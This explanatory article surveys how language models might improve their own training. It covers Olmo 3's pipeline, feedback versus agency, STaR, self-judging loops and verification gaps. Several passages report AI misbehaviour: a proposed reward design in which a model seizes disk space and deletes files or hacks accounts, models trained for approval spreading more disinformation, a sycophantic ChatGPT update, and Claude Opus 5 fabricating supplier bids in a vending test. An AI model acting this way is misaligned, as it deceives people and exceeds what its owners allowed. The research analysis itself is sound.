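# Agency and feedback in self-improving AI, and whether language models can improve their own training

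## What it means for a language model to improve its own training

A self-improving AI system is one that helps make itself or its successors better. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of that work would happen in training, the process that uses large amounts of text and computation to produce a usable system. People already use models to write training examples, grade answers and program the training software. Whether models could run the process themselves, and keep getting better results from it, is a harder question. The answer seems to depend on feedback that tells better from worse, and on agency, the power to choose what to try next.

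### From raw text to an assistant

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training means adjusting the weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Developers keep many checkpoints, partly so that they can return to an earlier one if a later stage goes wrong.

Most companies publish only a model's finished weights, if anything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, published nearly everything for its Olmo 3 family: the data, the code and a checkpoint from each major milestone, all for outsiders to inspect or build on. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made a small assistant, the Instruct model with 7 billion weights.

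The model first learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Two shorter rounds of the same training follow, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the other on 50 billion tokens with many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions as if it were continuing an exam paper.

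Everything after that is post-training. It begins with fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of examples. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training on pairs of a prompt and a response, in which the model learns to predict the response token by token. Ai2 used about 2.15 million prompts for this step. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote many of the responses.

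Preference training comes next. The model is now given two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and the software makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Ai2 produced many of its pairs without having anyone judge the responses: a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion weights wrote the preferred response and a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. The team compared this method with imitation on a sibling model that reasons at length before answering. Further fine-tuning on the large model's responses alone lowered the sibling's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas training that instead paired those responses with worse ones raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the good responses were no longer good enough to imitate, but that the contrast between good and bad still carried information.

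In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own responses, a verifier scores them, and the software makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a newer open model, describes a clear example. The verifier compares mathematical answers with an answer key and rewards a program only if it passes every test. Chat has no answer key, so Ai2 used another language model as the judge for that part of the training.

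On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-weight assistant scored 65.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 79.6 after preference training and 87.3 after reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning lowered its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, from 20.7 to 14.1. This recipe is still in use, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went through the same stages.

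### Feedback, agency and self-improvement

*Feedback* is information about how good an output or a change was, used to decide what to keep or reinforce. For example, if a program passes eight of its ten tests, that result is feedback on the program.

*Agency* is a system's power to choose which problems, data, methods or changes to try in pursuit of a goal. A system that finds its model is weak at geometry and decides to spend the next training run on geometry has some agency over training, even if it trains the model badly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy (the degree to which an agent acts without a user's involvement) from capability (how well it does on tests). *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for self-improvement, separating who selects and carries out the revisions from what the revisions achieve, which needs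 its own evidence.

*Self-improvement* is a process in which a system's own outputs change its later training or design, and its performance rises. Suppose a model writes a thousand solutions to mathematics problems, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model scores higher after training on the rest. This is self-improvement even though the checker is not part of the model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) also allows outside verifiers and even teacher models, but it requires that the loop run without continuing human annotation or correction and that each round build on the one before.

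Under the broader definition, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning was already a weak form of self-improvement, because the model's own answers were used to update its weights and it got better at mathematics. The model had feedback but almost no agency, since people chose the pool of problems, the scoring rules and the checkpoint to keep.

*Recursive self-improvement* also requires each gain to make the system better at producing the next one. For example, a model might find a way to speed up training, and its successor might then be better at finding such speed-ups. A model that gained two points in each of ten rounds of training on its own practice problems would not qualify unless the gains also made it better at setting the problems. As Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, repeated optimization does not by itself establish recursion. *How Could AI Eliminate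 Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursion can happen across a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, so it does not require a single program editing itself.

### Better answers, better weights and better successors

People use "self-improvement" for things that have little in common. A survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), not the one by Wu and colleagues with the same title, found the term applied to models revising their answers, models training on their own data, agents rewriting their own code and systems doing AI research.

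When a user asks a chatbot to check its essay and it fixes two errors, the essay is better and the weights are exactly what they were. Someone who opens a new conversation gets the old model. If the developer instead trains the model on its own corrected essays, the weights change and the gain can last. (The model does not reach in and edit numbers even then. It supplies the data, or the instructions, and ordinary training software does the rest.)

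A model can also train a different model. An AI system that plans and runs another model's training is called a training agent, and the model it trains is often much smaller. This training doesn't make the agent itself more capable. It becomes self-improvement only if the trained model takes over the agent's job or the same recipe works on the agent's successor. A recipe that works on a smaller model may not work on the successor, because a strong agent can write excellent examples for a weak model, but a frontier agent has no stronger model to write examples for its successor.

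A fourth possibility is for a system to rewrite the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and code around a model that acts as an agent, without changing the model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by whether the weights or the scaffold change. It describes changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to undo, and changes to the weights as slower but more stable.

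### A ladder of human control

These systems are often described as working "without human intervention", which could mean that nobody labelled the data or that nobody decided what the system was for. Six decisions cover most of what people might hand over to a system, and Olmo 3 is an example of people making all six themselves.

| Decision | What people decided for Olmo 3 | What handing it over would mean |
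|---|---|---|
| Data | Compared nine hand-built mixes of preference prompts | The system picks or writes the material it trains on |
| Training method | Set the order of the stages and tried out learning rates | The system chooses the algorithm and settings, or edits the training code |
| Goal | Wanted short, direct answers and skill with tools | The system decides what the next model should be good at |
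| Test | Chose the benchmarks and read sample answers | The system picks or writes the exam that decides what to keep |
| Computing budget | Added 21 days of reinforcement learning to a larger model after its release | The system decides how much computing to use and when to stop |
| Release | Published the weights | The system puts the result into use, or builds on it, without approval |

The human part was less formal than it appears in the table. Ettinger and colleagues chose the final checkpoint by its average score, the length of its answers and a "vibe test", in which people tried the model and looked for bad behaviour that the benchmarks had missed.

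Some rungs are riskier than others. If a system picks poor data, a test that people control will probably expose the mistake, but the mistake can go unnoticed if the system also picks the test. A mistaken release may be impossible to reverse, since anyone can copy published weights.

Real projects also span several levels. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, grades its developers' use of AI on a five-level scale. At level 4, the AI plans, carries out and repeats work within objectives that people set; at level 5, it also identifies the objectives. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2. The developers therefore think a single grade for the whole workflow would mislead.

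A person can also keep control of decisions when the work itself is automated. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), automatic components produce and test thousands of records, a task that a person would only slow down. A person can still control the scheduler, which determines which component runs next. The designers expect this arrangement in a first deployment in a new field, but they intend it to be temporary, with each role passing to an agent once the system's record is strong enough. For any claim of autonomy, it therefore helps to ask who controlled each of the six decisions during the experiment and whether anyone could have intervened.

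### From proving changes to testing them

The idea is older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which drew on talks from 1962 and 1963, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that one would exist within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The argument is valid, but Good starts from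 a machine that already surpasses people at everything, and so takes for granted that it can tell a better design from a worse one.

Jürgen Schmidhuber gave that missing step an exact form in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets it out, the machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part deals with the world, and the other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what anyone knows of the environment, and a utility function, for instance the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time $T$:

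$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's current state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ an average over the ways the environment might behave. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Once it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher. Leaving the program as it is includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not simply accept the first small gain it finds. It can change its utility function, but only if the change is provably better according to the old one. However, the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove.

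Almost no useful change to a language model agent can be proved useful in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool, such as one for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Schmidhuber proposes handling uncertainty by putting probabilities into the proof's axioms, which works in principle. In practice, nobody can write axioms that capture how billions of weights will respond to a new tool, and better theorem provers would not supply them. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the agent edit its own scaffold. They run each new version on a set of programming tasks and keep an archive of the versions that still work, and higher-scoring versions are more likely to be chosen for further changes.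 The agent does not change the model's weights or the search procedure, set by people, that maintains the archive and picks which version to modify next.

A proof covers everything the machine will ever do, if the axioms are right, but a test covers only the tasks in it. Zhang and colleagues therefore have to assume that a higher score on programming tasks means a better programmer, and that a better programmer is better at modifying itself. Some earlier programs left much of the judging of their changes to a person. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb for solving problems, but Ren and colleagues, following a criticism that Schmidhuber made in 1987, note that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune the rules that led nowhere.

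## Why improvement needs both feedback and agency

EURISKO could propose its own changes but needed a person to judge many of them. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, software scored every answer, but people decided what the model would practise. The claim that a system must be able to choose what to try and judge the results to keep improving without human help depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

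### A closed system and an outside observer

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) starts with an agent learning in a closed system, one that nothing enters or leaves. An observer outside the system judges whether the agent is getting better at whatever the observer cares about. Because the system is closed, that judgement never reaches the agent, which has to learn from a proxy inside the system, such as a reward function or a model that grades answers.

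Schaul's example is a system for mathematics. The observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2024. The agent gets a point for each new proof of any statement in a given collection, if the proof checker Lean accepts it. The agent can also write lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones) and store them for later. It therefore earns points for something other than what the observer wants, so the design works only if the growing stock of proofs eventually leads to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

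Schaul calls such a process recursive when the agent's outputs come back to it as inputs, which does not require each gain to make the next one easier. When those inputs and outputs are language, the name is "Socratic learning", after the philosopher who looked for knowledge in conversation. In principle it could take an agent far beyond its original data, under three conditions:

- **Feedback:** the proxy carries enough information to learn from, and it agrees with the observer's judgement.
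- **Coverage:** the agent's data reaches everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the agent has enough capacity, memory and computation.

Schaul treats feedback and coverage as the lasting limits, and sets scale aside because computing power may keep growing. Real training is seldom closed to outside input, since developers look at the results and users complain. The closed case is useful to study because it removes the people who would normally notice mistakes.

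### Why imitation gives no direction

Suppose a developer trains a successor model $R$ to imitate text written by the current model $Q$. The average loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = H + D$$

Here $H$ measures how unpredictable $Q$'s writing is, and training $R$ cannot change it. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $R$ differs from $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are identical. By this measure, the best possible successor is an exact copy. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) conclude in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that pure self-imitation has no direction of improvement. In practice the copy is inexact because the developer trains on a limited sample, but there is no reason to expect the errors to be improvements. If the successor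 does get better, something other than imitation caused the improvement, perhaps a filter or a proof checker.

This is the firmest premise in the argument. The feedback need not come from people. A chess program can play all its training games against itself and use the result of each game, determined by the rules, as feedback.

Good feedback is harder to find for language, and Schaul concludes that none of the usual sources would suffice in a closed system. Predicting the next token ties the model to real text but is a poor guide to whether an answer is useful. Human preferences reflect what people want, more or less by definition, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. A reward model trained on past preferences can run without people, but the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes, especially on text unlike the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning does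 not fix this, because it adjusts the agent's behaviour to the feedback without correcting the feedback itself. The model could also check its own work, although *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that small models frequently changed correct answers to wrong ones when they did so.

### From coverage to agency

Feedback can only rank what the agent has tried. A grader may reliably prefer a short geometric proof to a long algebraic one, but if the model only writes algebraic proofs, that preference cannot affect its training. Schaul makes the general point that even feedback that never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one does not guarantee that the agent will find the better one. The agent therefore also needs broad coverage of possible behaviours. The observer usually withholds the test tasks, so the agent cannot practise them and has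 to explore.

Schaul's second condition, coverage, does not by itself require the model to have agency. People can supply coverage by collecting a wide range of problems, as Ai2 did. The case for agency needs another premise, that the right problems to practise depend on what the model can already do. As the model learns, some problems become too easy to teach it anything, and others that were too hard become solvable. Someone therefore has to keep revising the selection, and if people don't, the system needs the agency to do it itself.

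A program that picks problems at random would supply variety, but variety is not enough for improvement. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if what it produces stays both novel and learnable to an observer. In their example, a television showing random static stops being novel once the viewer has learned what static is like. A television that jumps between unrelated channels keeps surprising the viewer, but it isn't learnable, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one. Randomly chosen problems could likewise lose their novelty or be impossible to learn from.

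An agent can keep improving for longer if it has a very long list of tasks and a good scheduler to choose among them. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated 3D world, had 25 billion task variants, and its training software favoured those the agent could learn the most from. Even so, Hughes and colleagues report that novelty began to level off after about a month. They attribute this to limits in both the range of tasks and the size of the agent's network, so a bigger network might have learned more from the same tasks.

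In Schaul's basic proposal, an agent plays many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with rules for an exchange and a score at the end. A narrow game can have a reliable score, and playing many different games provides coverage. The surrounding system picks the next game. Schaul then considers adding agency by letting the agent switch games when it likes, and finally by letting it write new ones. This might improve the results dramatically, but Schaul warns that it could also add risks of collapse or misalignment. Choosing and inventing games has no score of its own, and it is an open question whether a substitute such as the agent's rate of learning would be good enough. A system with more agency therefore needs more feedback.

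### Planning and assessing the learning itself

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that a system needs more than a fixed, human-written rule for choosing its own tasks if it is to keep improving. In their view, an agent has to know what it can and cannot do, plan what to learn and how, and check whether the plan worked. They call this metacognition, a term from psychology for thinking about one's own thinking. They accept that people may build the agent and tell it to reflect, as long as the agent makes the decisions while it is learning.

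A fixed, human-designed loop can fail in two ways. First, the tasks may change. A loop that trains a model on solutions with the right answer works well for arithmetic, but is no use for a skill that has no answer key. Second, the model may outgrow the loop. If its ability to produce answers improves faster than its ability to check them, a method that relies on self-checking loses its effect.

Liu and van der Schaar's best evidence is a comparison of existing systems. In STaR, a model attempts problems with known answers and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, while people provide the problems and the method. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its own skills, uses that record to choose its next task, and saves each new skill as a short program. They note that Voyager outperformed versions with outside guidance, including one that followed a curriculum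 designed by an expert.

Voyager's results directly support letting a system choose its tasks, but they come from Minecraft, where good feedback is easy to get because it is easy to tell whether the agent has made a pickaxe. Voyager also learns by storing programs, without changing its model's weights or its method of learning. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that few systems, if any, revise how they learn, and that their hypothesis still needs rigorous studies. The case for letting a system choose what it learns is therefore stronger than the case for letting it choose how it learns.

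They also don't want to give an agent complete control of its own learning, because it might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people value. They would rather have people and the agent share the work, for example by having people set the objectives and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

### A worked example

Suppose a system proposes changes to its own training, such as new data or a different learning rate, and 20% of these changes would raise its performance by 2 points while 80% would lower it by 1 point. If the system keeps every change, it loses 0.4 points per proposal on average (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1).

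Adding a test that passes 80% of the good changes and 30% of the bad ones turns the loss into a small gain. The good changes that pass add 0.32 points per proposal and the bad ones subtract 0.24, for a net gain of 0.08.

Next, suppose the system learns from its record which kinds of change tend to work, so that 40% of its proposals are good. With the same test, it gains 0.46 points per proposal.

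| Average change per proposal | 20% of proposals are good | 40% of proposals are good |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every change | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| Keep only what passes the test | +0.08 | +0.46 |

The system also has to be able to propose new changes. If people give it a fixed list of ten changes, two good and eight bad, it can gain at most 4 points before the list runs out, even with a perfect test.

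The top right cell weakens the argument. When 40% of the proposals are good, a system that tests nothing still gains 0.2 points per proposal, so feedback on each change is not necessary for improvement. But feedback makes improvement more reliable. Over ten proposals, a system without the test has about a 38% chance of ending up worse than it started, against about 7% with the test. The claim should therefore be that *consistent* improvement needs feedback. The system may also have learned to make such good proposals from the results of earlier changes, or from the human expertise in its training data, and in either case somebody or something had already sorted good ideas from bad ones.

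A test that used to produce a gain can also start to cause a loss, even if the test itself stays the same. If the easy improvements run out and the share of good proposals falls below about 16%, the changes it accepts will do more harm than good overall.

The arithmetic assumes that the effects of separate changes add up, which they may not. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and its early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. A system that tests its changes one at a time could also miss their combined effect.

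An experiment by Zenil and colleagues compares the two ingredients more directly, though without a language model. They picked 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of zeros and ones, and gave a search program the first eight digits. The program then had 14 rounds to work out the rule, under one of three arrangements:

| Where each new digit came from | Accuracy on later digits | Rules found exactly |
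|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true value of a digit picked at random | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value of a digit the program chose | 100% | 100% |

When the program accepted its own predictions as evidence, it did little better than a coin toss, even though its chosen rule agreed with all the evidence it had accepted. Nearly all the improvement came from true answers. Choosing the question also helped. When the program asked about the digit its leading candidates left most uncertain, it found the rule in about five rounds on average, compared with seven for random questions.

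In these results, agency looks more like a way to save time than a requirement. But there were only 11,250 possible rules, and every answer was correct and free. A language model's training can be changed in far more ways, and finding out whether a change helped may take an expensive training run. Random choice should do much worse there, although this experiment doesn't measure how much worse.

### Feedback on acting and feedback on learning

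Some accounts define agency in terms of feedback, so the two can't be treated as separate ingredients. *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device that creates a feedback loop between the world and itself. A car that monitors traffic and adjusts its route has such a loop, while one that follows a hard-coded series of turns does not.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, put a similar idea into mathematics. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations influence its actions, and its empowerment is how much its actions influence what it observes later. For a particular agent and environment, these are flows of information in opposite directions:

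$$\text{plasticity} = I(O \to A), \qquad \text{empowerment} = I(A \to O)$$

where $O$ stands for the observations and $A$ for the actions. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both are above zero. If so, an agent without feedback is a contradiction in terms.

A system can have a feedback loop with the world and still not improve. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, which makes the room warmer, but it never gets better at heating rooms because nothing in the loop changes its rule. To improve, it would need information about whether a different rule would work better.

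The same distinction applies to a training agent. When it starts a training run, reads an error message, fixes the code and tries again, it is using feedback on acting, and it could hardly finish the job otherwise. But a run can finish without errors and still produce a worse model. To detect this, the agent has to compare the model before and after training, which is feedback on learning. An agent that picks new data every week but never makes this comparison has agency and plenty of feedback on acting, but it can't tell whether it is improving the model.

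Abel and colleagues allow for this distinction, since their mathematics can also measure how observations influence an agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Liu and van der Schaar likewise separate reflection on a task from reflection on the learning process. They add that an agent can often draw on more information when judging its learning, because it can look back over a long record of progress.

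Feedback and agency are separable but not independent. The system in the worked example could not have raised its share of good proposals to 40% without learning which earlier proposals had worked.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot have maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment over the same period. They imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse keeps getting new information but has no control. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. A model that writes its own questions, answers them and grades the answers is rather like the mouse at that end. The theorem is about information flow and doesn't directly apply to training, but it does suggest a reason to keep some of the feedback out of the agent's control.

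### A number that is hard to fake

A self-improving system can take its feedback from the outside world. In *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*, Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025) propose using any number as a reward if it has no upper limit and the system can influence but not fake it. Their examples are the value of a trading account, the number of followers of a social media account and the amount of disk space the system occupies. In the disk-space design, a language model writes scripts to take over storage, a checker measures how much space each script gained, and the results become training data without anyone having to grade them. This reward also encourages exploration, because once the system has filled the empty space, it must learn to move, compress or delete whatever is in the rest.

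The design thus has both feedback and agency, and it would probably make a system better at something. But a number that is hard to fake can still be the wrong one to optimize. Alhajir and colleagues accept any trick that doesn't edit the number itself, and they explicitly count buying followers or hacking the owner's other trading accounts as a success. They concede that the disk-space version is "essentially a predatory operating system" and too ungovernable to sell. Its feedback would be perfectly accurate about disk space but would not show whether the owner had wanted the files it removed.

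*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when language models are trained to win over an audience. Two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another model simulated audiences that chose between competing versions, and El and Zou trained the two models on the winners. On social media, the trained Qwen model beat its untrained version in up to 57.5% of contests, while the share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Across the two models and five measures of harmful content, the rate rose in nine of ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

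The exception was Llama on social media, where the audience also preferred the trained model but disinformation fell. Training for approval therefore does not always make a model less truthful, and some of the increases in falsehood were small. The gains in approval also appeared outside the simulation. El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. That model had also become slightly more likely to misrepresent the product.

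Similarly, one of the changes in OpenAI's sycophantic update was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, but it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Profit is harder to fake than a thumbs-up, but it can also reward dishonest behavior. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model finished with a record average balance of $11,182, but it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The test involved no training, but if a developer trained the next model on the most profitable runs, the fabricated bids would go into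 its training data as examples of good work.

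## Feedback with a fixed training recipe

In the simplest self-improvement loops, such as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, people decide how to train the model, and the model only supplies answers. Every round has the same steps: generate answers, check them and retrain on the good ones. These loops often improve the model for a few rounds before the gains level off, for reasons that are fairly well understood.

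### STaR: learning from an answer key

Models tend to do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning first, but examples of good reasoning are expensive to collect. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model produce its own. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples. One round goes as follows:

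1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. A program compares the answers with the key and discards any reasoning that led to a wrong one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the right answer and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. Successful attempts join the training data with the hint removed, as if the model had needed no help.
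4. The training software fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept, and the result writes the answers in the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 36.6% with only worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after training on the answers without reasoning. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 3.1% to only 10.7%.

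Checking against the answer key tests only the final answer, not the reasoning. With five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, and when it is, the bad reasoning behind it goes into the training data. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied answers to get more correct ones, the trained models got worse, because more of the right answers came from bad reasoning. The starting model also has to be capable enough to improve this way. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not do so even on addition.

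Later work improved the recipe without changing who controlled it. STaR discards wrong answers, whereas a successor, V-STaR, uses them to train a separate verifier. *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a 2025 survey, reports a resulting gain of 4% to 17% on common code and mathematics tests.

Generating new answers during training also helps. Kadlčík and Štefánik (2024), in *Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning*, retrained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems it had already seen. When the model trained on one batch of its own answers, its score on held-out problems from the same collection rose from 26.3% to 37.9%. When it kept generating new answers during training, the score reached 49.6%.

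In both of those runs, the model learned from right and wrong answers. In a continuous run where it only imitated right answers, it did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Its score on one multiple-choice test fell from 37.8% to 7.9%, largely because it stopped formatting its answers correctly. It also learned to leave out most of its reasoning, which checking against the answer key did not discourage.

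### Models as their own judges

A request such as "help me write a polite refusal" has no answer key. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers. They first trained Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote new requests. The model in training wrote four answers to each request and scored them out of five. Preference training then taught it to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

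A GPT-4 judge compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before any training on its own judgements, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. It also became a slightly better judge, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. This was the most interesting result because it meant the feedback could improve along with the answers.

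However, some of the gain may have come from length, since model judges tend to prefer long answers and the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds. The model improved little at mathematics and reasoning, and its GSM8K score fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge.

*Meta-Rewarding* was an attempt to train the judge directly. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights answers requests, judges its answers, and then compares pairs of its own judgements to decide which is more accurate. Preference training uses both kinds of comparison. To stop answers from growing, the recipe also favours the shorter of two answers with similar scores. The researchers ran the older method with the same length control for comparison:

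| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges its answers | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Model also judges its judgements | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The older method had nearly levelled off by the fourth round, while the new one was still gaining. But the extra layer of judging quickly developed a bias towards higher scores. When comparing two judgements, the model at first preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time. A round later, it did so 98% of the time, almost regardless of which was more accurate. The judge's average score also rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Adding another judge delayed the problem, but that judge also needed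 checking.

### The generation-verification gap

It is often easier to check an answer than to produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement. Let $J(f)$ be the average true score of model $f$'s answers. A second model $g$, which may be the same as $f$, gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a rule $w$ turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The generation-verification gap is the improvement from filtering alone:

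$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ means $f$'s answers after the filter. If retraining reproduces the filtered answers to within $\varepsilon$, the new model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. Even a model that writes excellent answers therefore has nothing to gain if its checks cannot separate the good ones from the bad.

For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its check accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the check keeps 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 17 points. If the retrained model reproduces that mix and the check still accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers, 88% of the answers kept in the second round are right. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, so the model's accuracy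 would approach 100% even though its check is mediocre.

That conclusion depends on the check being equally likely to catch every error. Suppose instead that 16 of the 40 wrong answers contain a mistake that the check always misses, such as a misreading of the question that the model repeats when it checks. The check always catches the other 24. The first round looks the same, but after it every remaining error is one that the check accepts. Since the check still rejects a tenth of the right answers, further rounds do slight harm:

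| Share of kept answers that are right | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error is equally easy to catch | 60% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| The check always misses some errors | 60% | 77% | 75% | 73% |

Real models behave more like the second row. Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen 1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion weights, and the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. By then the 7-billion-weight model was more likely to be right on its first attempt, but it solved fewer problems than before when given many attempts at each, probably because it had settled on wrong answers that passed its check.

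They tested this explanation by changing how answers were checked. The decline disappeared when they checked against the true answers. Using a model ten times larger as the judge helped but did not eliminate the decline, because that model also accepted some wrong answers.

The size of the gap also depends on the task:

- **Trivia:** A Qwen 2 model with 72 billion weights got 41% of questions right, but checking its own answers improved this by less than one point. To check a fact, a model generally has to know it.
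- **Small sudoku puzzles:** The same model solved 9% of puzzles at first, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen 2 models gained almost nothing, although the rules for checking a sudoku are simple.
- **School mathematics:** Most medium and large models had a positive gap. Requiring an answer to pass two different checks often widened it, from 5.3 and 2.8 points separately to 7.7 together for one small model.

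### Sharpening

It may seem odd that a model can improve at all with no information from outside. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training cannot create information the model does not already contain. They argue that it can make the information easier to get at. A model may recognise a good answer that it rarely produces, and training can make that answer its usual one. They call this sharpening:

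$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The sharpened model $\hat{\pi}$ responds to a prompt $x$ with the answer $y$ that the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ rates most highly. The rating $r_{\text{self}}$ can be a score out of ten, but the simplest version is the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. Picking the most likely next word at each step can miss the most probable answer, since a likely first word can lead to an unlikely answer overall. In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 complete answers often beat picking the most likely word at each step.

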